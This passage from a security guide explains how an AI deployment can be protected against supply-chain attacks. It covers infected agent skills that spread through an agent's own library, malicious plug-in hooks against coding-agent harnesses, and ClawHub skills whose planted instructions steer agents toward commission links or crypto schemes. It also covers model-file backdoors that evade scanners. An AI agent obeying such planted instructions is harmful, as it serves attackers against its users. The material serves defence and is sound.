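Even after the original malicious skills were deleted from the library, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4 retrieved infected skills in about 65 per cent of later tasks, because the new skills they had written were general enough to reuse. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rate was barely higher, at 66.7 per cent, when the originals stayed in the library. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied the malicious code most often at the start, but its new skills were so specific to their tasks that it never retrieved the infected ones again. Writing widely reusable tools is normally a good thing, but it also helps an infection spread.

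Wu and colleagues conclude that the owner has to clean the whole library. A marketplace can withdraw a malicious skill, much as PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, but it can't remove the copies an agent has made. The agent will have given those copies its own names, so a search for the withdrawn skill's name would miss them.

A fixed instruction in the agent's system prompt to discourage this kind of copying cut the rate to 6.7 per cent or less without a significant loss in completed tasks. The paper describes the instruction as a soft control that depends on the model, and pairs it with a stricter check on what may enter the library. The instruction can only discourage new copies, so an owner who adds it after an infection still has to find the existing ones.

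The 68 per cent figure is not a forecast for ordinary offices, because the agents had to write a new tool for every task and half the library changed in each round. The researchers had also picked the 153 tasks because they involved software tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 41.8 per cent on those tasks and 25.8 per cent on the full set of 500. In a separate test of that model, apparently with the originals still in place, replacing a quarter of the library each round stopped the infection from growing, while replacing three quarters took it to 60.1 per cent, and it was still rising.

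Retraining can reintroduce malicious content in the same way. If malware in the example company's gateway had altered the model's answers for a month, the saved conversations would include those altered answers. The planned fine-tuning run would then train a model whose original weights were good to reproduce them, even though the company had already repaired the gateway.

### What to check in the example system

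After a malicious update, the company should first determine the earliest date the code could have run. Many places in the checklist hold dated files or records, and that date shows how far back to search them. If malicious code may still be running, someone should capture the machine's memory before restarting or updating it.

The item in the last row has no update channel of its own. It is listed because updating any of the other parts leaves the company's passwords and keys unchanged.

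| Part | What an update replaces | What it leaves | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware and accelerator drivers | The firmware of one device, or one driver | The firmware of every other device | Each device's firmware and driver, compared with the maker's release; captured memory |
| Operating system | The patched system files | Usually the firmware; user accounts, scheduled tasks and added startup programs | Startup programs, scheduled tasks, accounts, and the SSH keys allowed to log in |
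| vLLM | vLLM and some of its libraries | Other files in the same Python environment, and everything below it | Files that belong to no installed package |
| Libraries under vLLM and LiteLLM | The libraries whose versions change | Files that a malicious version wrote outside its own folder; stored copies of old packages | Whatever runs when Python starts; package caches |
| LiteLLM | The gateway's software | Its database, the machine underneath, and other machines it could reach | Keys and users in the database; unfamiliar programs on those machines |
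| Build tools | The tool itself | Everything the company built with the bad version | Container images and packages built since the earliest date |
| Model files | The files that changed in the new commit | Older downloads and copies on other servers | The commit and files that each server actually loads |
| Coding agent | The harness | Plug-ins, settings, memory, and any skills the agent wrote | The agent's folders in each user's account and each project |
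| Plug-ins | The plug-in's own folder | Changes that its hooks made elsewhere; code that the agent copied from its skills | Hooks and settings that match no approved plug-in; the agent's own skills |
| Memory and settings | Only the lines that somebody edits | All earlier entries | Entries that give standing instructions or send data to outside addresses |
| Saved conversations | Nothing; new records join the old ones | Every record made during the infection | Records since the earliest date, before any training run |
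| Accounts and keys | Nothing | Every password, token and key that the malicious code could read | Login records, unused accounts, and keys that nobody can account for |

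## Checking an update before it is installed

An owner who rejects a malicious update before installing it does not have to search the system for it afterwards. The owner first checks whether the file is the one the publisher released, who approved it and whether it is current. The owner then checks how the publisher built the file and whether outsiders have had time to examine it. The checks follow this order because a build record is useless if it describes a different file.

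### Hashes and digital signatures

SHA-256, the usual hash function for fingerprinting a file, produces a 256-bit hash, which most programs display as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one in a trusted reference, the owner can treat the download as identical to the file the reference describes.

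How much a matching hash proves depends on where the reference hash came from. If the reference hash is on the same web page as the download, an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account can replace both. A hash that the owner recorded when testing an earlier download is more useful. A match with that hash proves that the file has not changed since the test, although the tested file may already have been malicious.

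A digital signature saves the owner from finding a trusted hash for every release. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeping the private key secret and making the public key available to everyone. To sign a file, the publisher's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The owner's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches both the file and the key. The owner has to obtain the public key safely only once. A public key that arrives in the same download as the file is no evidence that the file is genuine, since an attacker could supply both.

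A valid digital signature proves that someone who could use the private key signed that exact file, but that person may be an intruder. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a break-in at the Linux company Red Hat in August 2008. The attacker got a company machine to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat believed that the private key never left its special hardware, but customers' machines would still have accepted the packages, and the company had no secure way to make those machines stop trusting them. The paper therefore treats the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to stealing the key. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October had the same ability.

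Some manufacturers protect updates with a secret stored in every product they sell. *CVE-2026-1442* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes such a flaw in robots made by Unitree, including the four-legged Go2. Unitree encrypts its firmware updates, but an attacker can obtain the encryption key material and alter an update that the robot will then trust. As of 26 February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all the company's products. *CVE-2026-1442* (INCIBE, 2026), the entry from Spain's national cyber security institute, classes the flaw as a hard-coded key, meaning one built into the product. With a digital signature, the robot would hold only the public key, which can check an update but can't sign one.

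In *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, the security company VicOne claims that attackers can use the flaw to silently deliver altered firmware containing a backdoored AI model through the manufacturer's own update service. According to the official NVD record, robots may trust altered firmware, but there was no publicly documented way to insert malicious firmware without the owner's knowledge when the record was published. The flaw is a good reason to distrust Unitree firmware from any source other than Unitree, but it isn't evidence that anyone has taken over the company's update service.

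### The Update Framework

A file with a valid digital signature can still be the wrong one to install. An attacker who controls a download server can offer last year's release, which has known flaws but a signature that is still valid. Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF), an open standard for update systems that deals with this problem and limits the harm from stolen keys.

TUF divides authority among four roles. Each role signs a small file of metadata (information about other files). For each role, the publisher sets a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign before a user's software accepts the file. The last column of the table applies to a thief who has enough keys to meet one role's threshold and can also answer the user's download requests.

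| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys belong | What a thief could do with them alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The keys and threshold of every role | Offline, and rarely used | Anything, by naming new keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that users may install | Offline | Nothing at once |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file at one moment | Offline if possible | Nothing at once |
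| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot file | On a server that signs automatically | Hide new releases until another role's file expires |

The snapshot role is called "release" in the 2010 paper. The targets role can delegate, so there can be many targets files. For example, a registry might trust each developer's keys only for that developer's packages.

The user's software, called the client, comes with a root file. The client first updates this file, then downloads the timestamp file, which identifies the right snapshot file, which in turn identifies the right targets file. At each step the client counts the keys used to sign the file and checks the file's version number and expiry date. Finally, it downloads the update and compares its hash with the one in the targets file.

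These steps protect against three attacks that a digital signature on the update alone does not. If an attacker replays an old version, the client rejects it because its metadata has a lower version number than the client has already seen. If an attacker withholds a new version, they have to keep presenting the same old timestamp file, which soon expires. The client can't force the attacker to deliver the update, but it can warn the owner that something is wrong. To mix versions, such as a new program with an old, vulnerable library, an attacker would need a snapshot file listing a combination that the publisher never released.

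An owner can check for gaps in this protection. According to the TUF specification, a client compares the version numbers in new metadata with those in the last metadata it stored. A build machine that starts from an empty disk every week has no stored metadata to compare, so only the expiry dates protect it from a replay. Samuel and colleagues add that an attacker who can set back a machine's clock can make expired metadata look current.

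#### Two keys out of three

Suppose a publisher gives each of three engineers a different targets key, which they keep on separate machines, and sets the signature threshold at two. An attacker steals one key and also controls the network between the publisher and a user.

The attacker writes a targets file that lists a malicious release and signs it with the stolen key. The client requires two valid digital signatures, finds only one, and discards the file. Signing twice with the same key doesn't help, because the client counts each key only once. The attacker also can't lower the threshold or add a key, because the root file holds those settings. The attacker can still block the user's downloads, which doesn't require a key.

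The publisher can keep releasing updates with the other two keys. To revoke the stolen key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that omits it. Until they do, which may take a long time if nobody notices the theft, the attacker needs only one more key to meet the threshold.

Even with two stolen targets keys, an attacker can't install anything, because a malicious release also needs new files signed with the snapshot and timestamp keys. But many publishers may keep both of those keys on one server that signs automatically, so a single break-in there would give the attacker both. If the attacker has enough root keys to meet the root threshold, the specification advises assuming that users' machines have been taken over, because safe recovery is nearly impossible.

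If each key had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, a publisher with a single key would face a 5 per cent risk. If two of three keys had to sign, the risk of enough keys being stolen would be 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. This lower risk depends on the thefts being independent, and Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together are likely to be no safer than one key. For small projects, they accept two keys that must both sign. If thefts are independent, the risk is then 0.25 per cent, but losing either key halts releases until the root role replaces it.

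PyPI, where the example company gets its gateway software, has been slow to adopt TUF. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed it in September 2013. The proposal had not reached production by July 2024, according to EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024), and in February 2026 its official status was "Accepted", which for a Python proposal means agreed but unfinished. A ready-made TUF service for registries may help. *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release* (De Araujo, 2025) announced the service's first stable version in August 2025.

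### Public logs, build records and signed models

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a long-lived private key. The person or program releasing a file logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The publisher signs the file with that key, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log called Rekor.

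Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a model signed in this way. The user must specify which account should have signed the model and which company vouches for that account. If the check passes, it proves that someone in control of the account signed these files and that the signing is on public record. If the user accepts any account, a pass shows only that someone signed the files.

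The log can't stop a thief who has taken over the right account, but it gives the publisher a chance to notice a release that nobody there made, if someone is watching. In a mailing-list discussion, Josefsson (2026) did not see Sigstore's reliance on a central log as a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses can watch it. He was more critical of how users find out which key to trust. He thought PGP, an older signing system, keeps having trouble with this because it at least tries to solve the problem, while its newer competitors have given up.

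A provenance record identifies the build service that made a file, the source code it used and the instructions it followed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records, and in-toto is a related framework for signed statements about each step from source to release. Google (2023) presents SLSA as an addition to signing, because users can't learn everything they want to know about a model from its signature. According to Sigstore, signing protects a model against tampering after publication, while SLSA protects it against tampering during the build.

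If the build record passes verification, the owner knows what the build service reported about the file. The owner still has to compare that report with the expected values, including the exact spelling of the repository's name. LiteLLM's October build records, for example, had an extra hyphen in the name. The record doesn't show whether the source code was safe.

One model often consists of many large files, so the model-signing specification of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, covers the whole set with one digital signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature is in a separate file. A publisher can produce the signature with a company's existing keys, a plain key pair or Sigstore.

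Some large publishers and hubs have adopted the specification. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models, has tried a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them, according to OpenSSF. Signing at upload spares authors extra work, but it can't reveal a change that an intruder made between training and upload. Maruseac, quoted by OpenSSF, advises signing a model when training it and verifying it at every use.

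The share of public models that are signed in 2026 is unclear. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured the practice on Hugging Face, PyPI, Docker Hub and the Java registry Maven, but it came out before the OpenSSF specification. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published a guide in March with maturity levels for model signing and an account of NVIDIA's experience. Neither gives a current figure, so an owner should not expect a model from Hugging Face to be signed. Without a signature, the best available check is to pin the commit and record the files' hashes, which at least reveals any later change.

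### Keenadu, a backdoor with valid digital signatures

In *Divide and conquer* (February 2026), the security company Kaspersky described Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of Android tablets from several manufacturers. The malicious code was in a system library that every app loads, so it ran inside every app and gave its operators almost unlimited control of the tablet. They used it mainly for advertising fraud. Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or its modules.

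One of the manufacturers, Alldocube, publishes its firmware, so Kaspersky could examine successive versions. Every Alldocube image had a valid digital signature. The iPlay 50 mini Pro firmware of 18 August 2023 contained Keenadu, and so did all the later versions that Kaspersky initially examined, including some released after Alldocube had acknowledged malware in one of its tablets. The first firmware for a sister model, the NFE, was dated 7 November 2023 and did not contain Keenadu. Every later version up to 20 May 2024 did, so installing one of these updates would have infected a clean NFE tablet.

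Kaspersky considers it "highly probable" that the code was added during the build. It argues that an intruder on the update server would also have needed the private keys to sign the altered firmware, but the intruder could have stolen those too. The better evidence is a malicious library that Kaspersky traced to a folder in the firmware's source code. The library was disguised as a component from the chip maker MediaTek, whose products have no such component. The manufacturers may therefore have signed the firmware without knowing what was in it.

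None of the checks described so far would have stopped it:

| Check | What a pass proves | Why Keenadu would pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | The file is the one in the reference | The manufacturer itself published the infected file |
| Digital signature | Someone who could use the private key approved the file | It did pass |
| TUF metadata | Enough keys approved the file, and it is current and belongs with the others | The key holders would have approved the release in good faith |
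| Public log | The signing is on public record | The manufacturer would have recognised the entry as its own |
| Provenance record | The build service reported this source and these instructions | The report would have been true, and the source contained the malicious library |

Samuel and colleagues say their design assumes that a project manages its own source code securely, and they leave the problem of securing it to others. Even rebuilding the firmware from the same source would have reproduced the backdoor.

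The fix also came as an update. Alldocube later sent Kaspersky several new firmware versions, and Kaspersky found no Keenadu in them. An owner who refused all further updates after hearing the news would have kept the backdoor.

### Pinning, waiting and approving new permissions

The remaining precautions don't depend on the publisher's honesty or competence. Pinning an exact version stops changes from arriving unannounced. The files under a version number can change, so the pin should include the hash of each file and cover indirect dependencies. Python's installer, pip, can refuse any package whose hash is not on the owner's list. But a pinned system also stops receiving fixes, which is what an attacker who withholds updates wants, so somebody has to check for new releases on a fixed schedule.

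Waiting a few days before installing a release gives other people time to find out whether it is malicious. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases of 2026 in under four hours, and defenders found the Tensorlake release in about 11 minutes. Even a one-day wait would almost certainly have kept an owner from installing any of them.

Those times cover only attacks that somebody caught, so the average for all attacks must be longer, perhaps much longer. Kaspersky reported the Keenadu backdoor about two and a half years after the earliest infected firmware it dates, although some tablet owners had noticed suspicious network traffic before the report. Keenadu's server sent no further malicious programs to a device until two and a half months after the backdoor first ran there, so an owner who tried the firmware on a spare tablet for a month would probably have seen no fraud.

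Waiting to install a new release works as long as security companies keep examining releases without putting them to real use. They found the problem in LiteLLM's October release within minutes. Without these companies, if everyone waited, there might be nobody left to discover an attack. The March attack on LiteLLM came to light because a researcher had installed the package. PyPI plans to add staged previews of releases and automated quarantine to the registry, but the Python Developer Tooling Handbook expects neither in 2026.

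Waiting to install an update leaves known flaws unfixed. Attackers can study a fix to learn what it repairs, then look for machines that lack it. TUF's *Security* counts keeping a user on an outdated version as an attack, and an owner's decision to wait has the same effect.

The example company rebuilds its gateway once a week, so a fix released at a random moment waits 3.5 days on average and seven at most. If the company accepted only releases at least three days old, the average wait would rise to 6.5 days and the maximum to ten. The extra delay seems acceptable for a routine release, but not for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using against machines on the internet.

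A sensible rule is to wait a few days before installing an update, unless it is an urgent security fix. Because an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix, the owner should first find the flaw in an independent source, such as a national vulnerability database, and confirm that the new version is the one that fixes it. The other checks take only minutes and still apply to urgent fixes.

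Some updates also require more permissions than the previous version. A plug-in might add a hook, or a tool might need access to another folder or an outside server. The owner should review each added permission as if it were a new installation, and allow the rest of the update to run only with the old permissions. The example company currently accepts plug-in updates automatically, including any new hooks. Its administrator could turn off automatic updates for third-party marketplaces and compare each new version's hooks with the old list before accepting it.

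Approving permissions separately shows only that someone agreed to what the update may do. A gateway already has the keys to every AI provider it uses, so a malicious release needs no new permission to steal them. The check also relies on the software that enforces the permissions. Keenadu, for example, could grant any permission to any app on an infected tablet without asking the owner.

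## Scanning files, packages and plug-ins

A file can come from the right publisher with a valid digital signature and still be malicious, as the Keenadu firmware was. A scanner examines the file's contents regardless of its origin. An owner can scan an update before installing it, or a system that has been in use for years. Scanning also takes little time or money, which is probably why so many claims that a system is clean rely on it.

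### Four ways to examine a file

The oldest method compares a file with detection patterns. The simplest pattern is the hash of a known malicious file, but it matches only exact copies. Antivirus companies also write patterns for distinctive pieces of code, which can match many variants of the same malware. These patterns raise few false alarms because an analyst has already judged the code they describe, but they are of little use against malware that no analyst has seen. A pass means that the file matched no pattern on the list at the time of the scan.

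Rules about suspicious features can catch new malware. For example, a rule might flag any add-on that reads saved passwords and contacts an outside server. But a harmless password manager does both, so rules like this raise more false alarms.

Many rules for scanning model files concern the functions that a file tells Python to import. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains that a scanner compares these imports with either a blocklist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of harmless ones. A blocklist misses any dangerous function that isn't on it, while an allowlist raises a false alarm for any harmless function that isn't on it. The paper attributes the high false-alarm rate of Fickling, an open-source scanner, to its allowlist.

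A scanner can apply patterns and rules without running the file. A third method runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. This can expose code that looks harmless when an analyst reads it. But the sandbox records only what happens during the run, so it can miss malicious activity that starts late, as Keenadu's fraud did. Running files also takes more computing time than reading them. ModelTracer, a scanner of this kind, loads a model and records its requests to the operating system. Pradhan and colleagues report that it found 14 malicious models among 12,793.

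The newest method is review by a language model. VirusTotal (2025), which runs submitted files through many antivirus engines, has a tool called Code Insight that uses language models to explain what code does. A language model can also review the English instructions in a skill, where detection patterns are of little use. However, its verdict is a judgement and may differ from one run to the next. The model also has to read whatever the attacker wrote, which could include text meant to influence the verdict.

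A scanner needs access to very little beyond the files it checks, whatever its method. The Trivy breach showed that attackers can use a scanner to break into a system, so scanners should run where they can't reach passwords or publishing tokens.

### Model files that can run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Some of these instructions make Python import a function by name and call it. This lets pickle store almost any object, but it also lets a pickle file run operating system commands. The commands run while the model is loading. The weights in the same file can be good, so testing the model's answers would not reveal the attack. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular library for building models.

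The safetensors format stores only weights. A file starts with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions for the loader to carry out. A specially made file could still run code by exploiting a bug in the loader, but a pickle file can run code without any bug.

Some formats look like plain data but are nearly as risky as pickle. Keras, a library for building models, and Skops, a library for storing them, describe the whole model in JSON, a text format. The loader turns parts of that text into Python objects, so safety depends on how strictly it checks them. All six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found were in these two libraries.

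Keras has a setting called "safe mode". Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and, in reply to one of their reports, refused to treat the setting as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed the reported flaw anyway. The setting's name still reassures people. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with a loading script rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the script turned safe mode on.

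By default, PyTorch loads pickle files in a restricted mode that accepts only weights and a few basic types of data. The mode blocks most attacks of this kind, but Pradhan and colleagues report getting past it, so safetensors is still safer.

A file that contains only weights doesn't include the code that combines them into a working model. If the user gets that code from the same stranger as the weights, the code could be malicious even if the weights file is safe to load. vLLM has its own code for many common types of model, so the example company would need the publisher's code only for an unusual one. Before running any scanner, the company can list the files in the model's repository and note which can run code. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors wouldn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

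### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco Talos, on every file whenever a publisher adds a commit. A file without a badge has not necessarily passed, because the scan may still be waiting to run or may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Picklescan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and flags suspicious ones. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog contribute scanners made for model files.

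In October 2025 Hugging Face also began showing results from VirusTotal. OpenClaw, an AI agent project that also uses VirusTotal, says the checks on Hugging Face only look up file hashes. If so, they work only for files that VirusTotal has already analysed.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the four other scanners. Several weeks after their six flaws became public, they uploaded an undisguised demonstration file for each, with Hugging Face's permission. They also uploaded Keras models with and without a Lambda layer, a component that can hold any Python code. ClamAV reported no issue with any of the files, and picklescan labelled all of them "not a pickle". The table gives the verdicts of the other two scanners and the overall label that visitors to the site saw.

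| Test file | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Keras flaw | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Second Keras flaw | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Third Keras flaw | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| First and second Skops flaws (two files) | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Third Skops flaw | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
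| Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer (two files) | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras models with no Lambda layer (two files) | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Four of the seven malicious files were labeled "Unsafe", two were labeled "Safe" and one had no label. Two of the four harmless files were also labeled "Unsafe".

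The reasons differ from scanner to scanner. Picklescan missed the third Skops file, a pickle with an unusual file extension, but flagged it when the researchers gave it a more common extension, so it had evidently relied on the file's name. Protect AI's scanner compares files with a list of defined threats. It detected the first Keras flaw, which Hugging Face had cited as an example when it announced new definitions. It also flagged harmless Lambda layers, because its definition checks whether a layer is present and not what the layer does. JFrog's report on the harmless models wrongly described their Lambda layers as containing malicious code.

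None of the scanners supported Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced and promotes as secure. Protect AI labelled the first two Skops files "No issue", when "not supported" would have been accurate. Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict from any scanner, so one scanner can catch what another misses, but it also shows every false alarm. No scanner could examine the two Skops files, so Hugging Face labelled them "Safe". Of the 53 people surveyed, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

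The companies' own claims are more favourable. Cisco announced in 2025 that an updated ClamAV could detect code-loading risks in common model files, including .pt and .pkl files. Hugging Face's chief technology officer called the protection comprehensive. The table includes no .pt or .pkl files, so ClamAV's results there don't refute Cisco's narrower claim, but they make it hard to accept that the protection is comprehensive.

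JFrog claimed in March 2025 that its scanner eliminated 96 per cent of the false alarms then appearing on Hugging Face. Its example was a harmless test file that other scanners had marked "Unsafe", although the filename included a notice that any detection would be a false alarm. *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face's documentation page for JFrog, explains that the scanner is meant to allow for harmless code in model files. In the test, however, the scanner flagged both harmless Lambda models. Two files are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that JFrog's alarms need checking too.

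Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security firm also uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners did not detect it. Trail of Bits was announcing its own scanner, so it stood to gain from the comparison, but its result agrees with the independent tests.

### Plug-in updates that add hooks

A hook can be a single command in a settings file, with no malicious program for a scanner to recognise. Li and colleagues first tested whether malicious hooks work. They prepared 40 attacks, each using a hook of the kind that an update could add to a trusted plug-in, and ran each attack on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five models, for a total of 1,000 runs. A run counted as a success only if a separate check confirmed the full intended effect, such as a change to a test file.

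The researchers confirmed the effect in 770 runs, or 77.0 per cent. Another 34 runs succeeded partly and 196 failed, but no harness explicitly blocked an attack. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Code, at 52.5 per cent, and most often against a harness called Hermes, at 92.5 per cent. Attacks meant to give an outsider continuing control were the least successful type, working 41.7 per cent of the time on average, partly because of restrictions on network access. An owner can therefore reduce the harm by limiting outgoing connections, even if every scanner misses the hook.

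These rates apply to cases where the user has already installed the plug-in and received the update. They do not measure how likely a real attacker is to reach that point.

The researchers then tested three checks that read files without running them, using 40 malicious plug-in packages and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, caught none of the malicious packages. Semgrep, a code checker they set up with five general rules, caught 19. HookPolicy, a set of eight rules they wrote specifically for hooks, caught 20. Together, the three caught 21 and missed 19 (47.5 per cent). None flagged a harmless package, but with only 40 tested, the actual false-alarm rate for any of them could be as high as about 9 per cent.

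The paper is a preprint. The researchers made both the malicious and the harmless samples, so the 47.5 per cent is not the miss rate for malware found in real marketplaces. Defender's zero is also less surprising because the samples were new and Microsoft presumably had no detection patterns for them. The researchers didn't test a sandbox or any commercial scanner designed for plug-ins. They reported their findings to the makers of all the affected harnesses and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper.

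### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace for skills that extend the OpenClaw agent. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. These skills told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was malware. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. The new finds included fake security scanners.

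ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal that month (The Hacker News, 2026). According to OpenClaw, ClawHub first packs each skill so that identical skills always have the same hash, then looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no Code Insight verdict for the skill, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and Code Insight reviews the instructions and any scripts. ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

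OpenClaw told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. It warned that a skill could contain instructions in ordinary language that direct an agent to do something malicious but don't match any detection pattern.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download. Two led Mac users to password-stealing malware, using the same kind of lure as more than 300 skills in the first campaign. Until mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit gave one of these two a "Pass" and the other no verdict. VirusTotal passed a third skill that delivered malware, although JFrog had exposed that skill in March. These three misses are hard to excuse because the attacks were already known.

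The other two skills did harm through the instructions they gave agents. One claimed to give financial advice but told the agent always to use links that earned its publisher a commission. It downloaded the list of links from the publisher's server each time it was used, so the publisher could change the recommendations without releasing a new version, and a daily rescan would have found the same files. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the skill's operator could buy first at the lowest price. A scanner can't easily distinguish such instructions from legitimate ones, because whether they are harmful depends on who profits and what the user knows.

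Unit 42's five cases don't establish a miss rate because Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious skills the scanners blocked over the same period. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest because it sells Koi's security product. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers' accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

### How much an alarm reveals

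The chance that a flagged file is malicious depends heavily on how common malicious files are. Suppose a hub has one million files, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner catches 95 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag 95 malicious files and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged file in 54, or 1.9 per cent, is malicious.

The assumption of 100 malicious files per million is fairly realistic for models. Pradhan and colleagues cite a search of about 760,000 models on Hugging Face that found 91 malicious ones, or about 120 per million. The true number could be higher, since the detector may have missed some. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI's scanner had checked 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That is 3.7 per cent, about 300 times the proportion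 in the other search. The two figures come from different methods, but the gap suggests that most of the flagged models contained something risky but were not actual attacks.

The same imaginary scanner's alarms would have been much more likely to be correct on ClawHub. Among the 2,857 skills in Koi's first audit, it would have flagged about 324 of the 341 malicious skills and 13 harmless ones, so about 96 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. An owner could therefore have deleted any flagged skill without much thought. An alarm on a randomly chosen model is a reason to find out which feature caused it before anyone loads the model.

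### How much a clean scan reveals

The more infections a scanner catches, the more a clean result lowers the chance that a machine is infected. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 machines are infected and that the scanner raises no false alarms. If it catches half of the infections, it passes 50 infected machines along with the 900 clean ones, so a machine that passes has a 50 in 950 chance of being infected, or about 5.3 per cent. If it catches 95 per cent, it passes only five infected machines, and the chance falls to 5 in 905, or about 0.6 per cent. If it catches none, as happened when Defender scanned the hook samples, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

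A scanner's detection rate depends on the kind of attack, so an owner rarely knows which rate to use. Pradhan and colleagues tested five open-source scanners, which on average caught 94 per cent of malicious models collected from Hugging Face but only 37 to 59 per cent of their own samples, depending on the type.

If a scanner detects 94 per cent of infections, a clean scan would reduce a 10 per cent chance of infection to about 0.7 per cent, but if it detects 37 per cent, the chance would fall only to 6.5 per cent. An owner who assumed the higher rate when the lower one applied would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about ten. Scanner makers can most easily measure detection of malware they already know, so an owner should ask which malware an advertised rate covers.

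The starting figure of 10 per cent also has to be based on evidence other than the scan. For the example company, the best evidence might be whether it rebuilt its gateway while a malicious LiteLLM release was available.

### Why a second scanner may add little

If two scanners each catch half of all infections and their misses are unrelated, both will miss a quarter. One clean scan would then reduce a 10 per cent chance of infection to 5.3 per cent, and a second would reduce it to 2.7 per cent. If both scanners miss the same half, the second scan adds nothing and the chance stays at 5.3 per cent.

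The results from Li and colleagues are close to that second case. HookPolicy caught 20 of the 40 malicious packages and Semgrep caught 19, including 18 that HookPolicy also caught. Together they caught 21, but would probably have caught 29 or 30 if their misses had been unrelated. In the example of the 1,000 machines, adding Semgrep and Defender to HookPolicy would lower the chance of infection after a clean result from 5.3 to 5.0 per cent.

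Scanners often share a blind spot because they use the same method or the same software. VirusTotal has been adding support for picklescan, which Hugging Face already runs, so a malicious file that picklescan misses on one site may well pass on the other. Cisco claimed in 2025 that ClamAV was the only antivirus engine on VirusTotal that could detect malicious models. If that was true, a model that passed every engine on VirusTotal had passed only one relevant check. Scanners that run on the same machine also share its operating system, so a rootkit there could hide malicious code from all of them.

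A second check adds more if it uses a different method from the first. After scanning a plug-in's files, the owner could run the plug-in in a sandbox, and someone could read each hook's command. If a package has public source code, the owner could also compare the package with that code. A report that cites several clean scans should state each scanner's method, the date of its detection patterns, and which files it could not read.

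## Why a scan can find nothing on an infected system

A scanner can have the right detection pattern for a piece of malware and still miss it, because the infected machine controls what the scanner reads. An owner can avoid much of this problem by examining the machine from outside. But even a scanner that can read every byte has to determine what each program would do, and computer scientists have known since 1987 that no scanner can always do this correctly.

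### How a rootkit falsifies the evidence

A scanner normally reads the disk through the kernel, the core of the operating system. To list the files in a folder, it sends a request to the kernel, which reads the disk and returns a list. The scanner gets the contents of each file in the same way.

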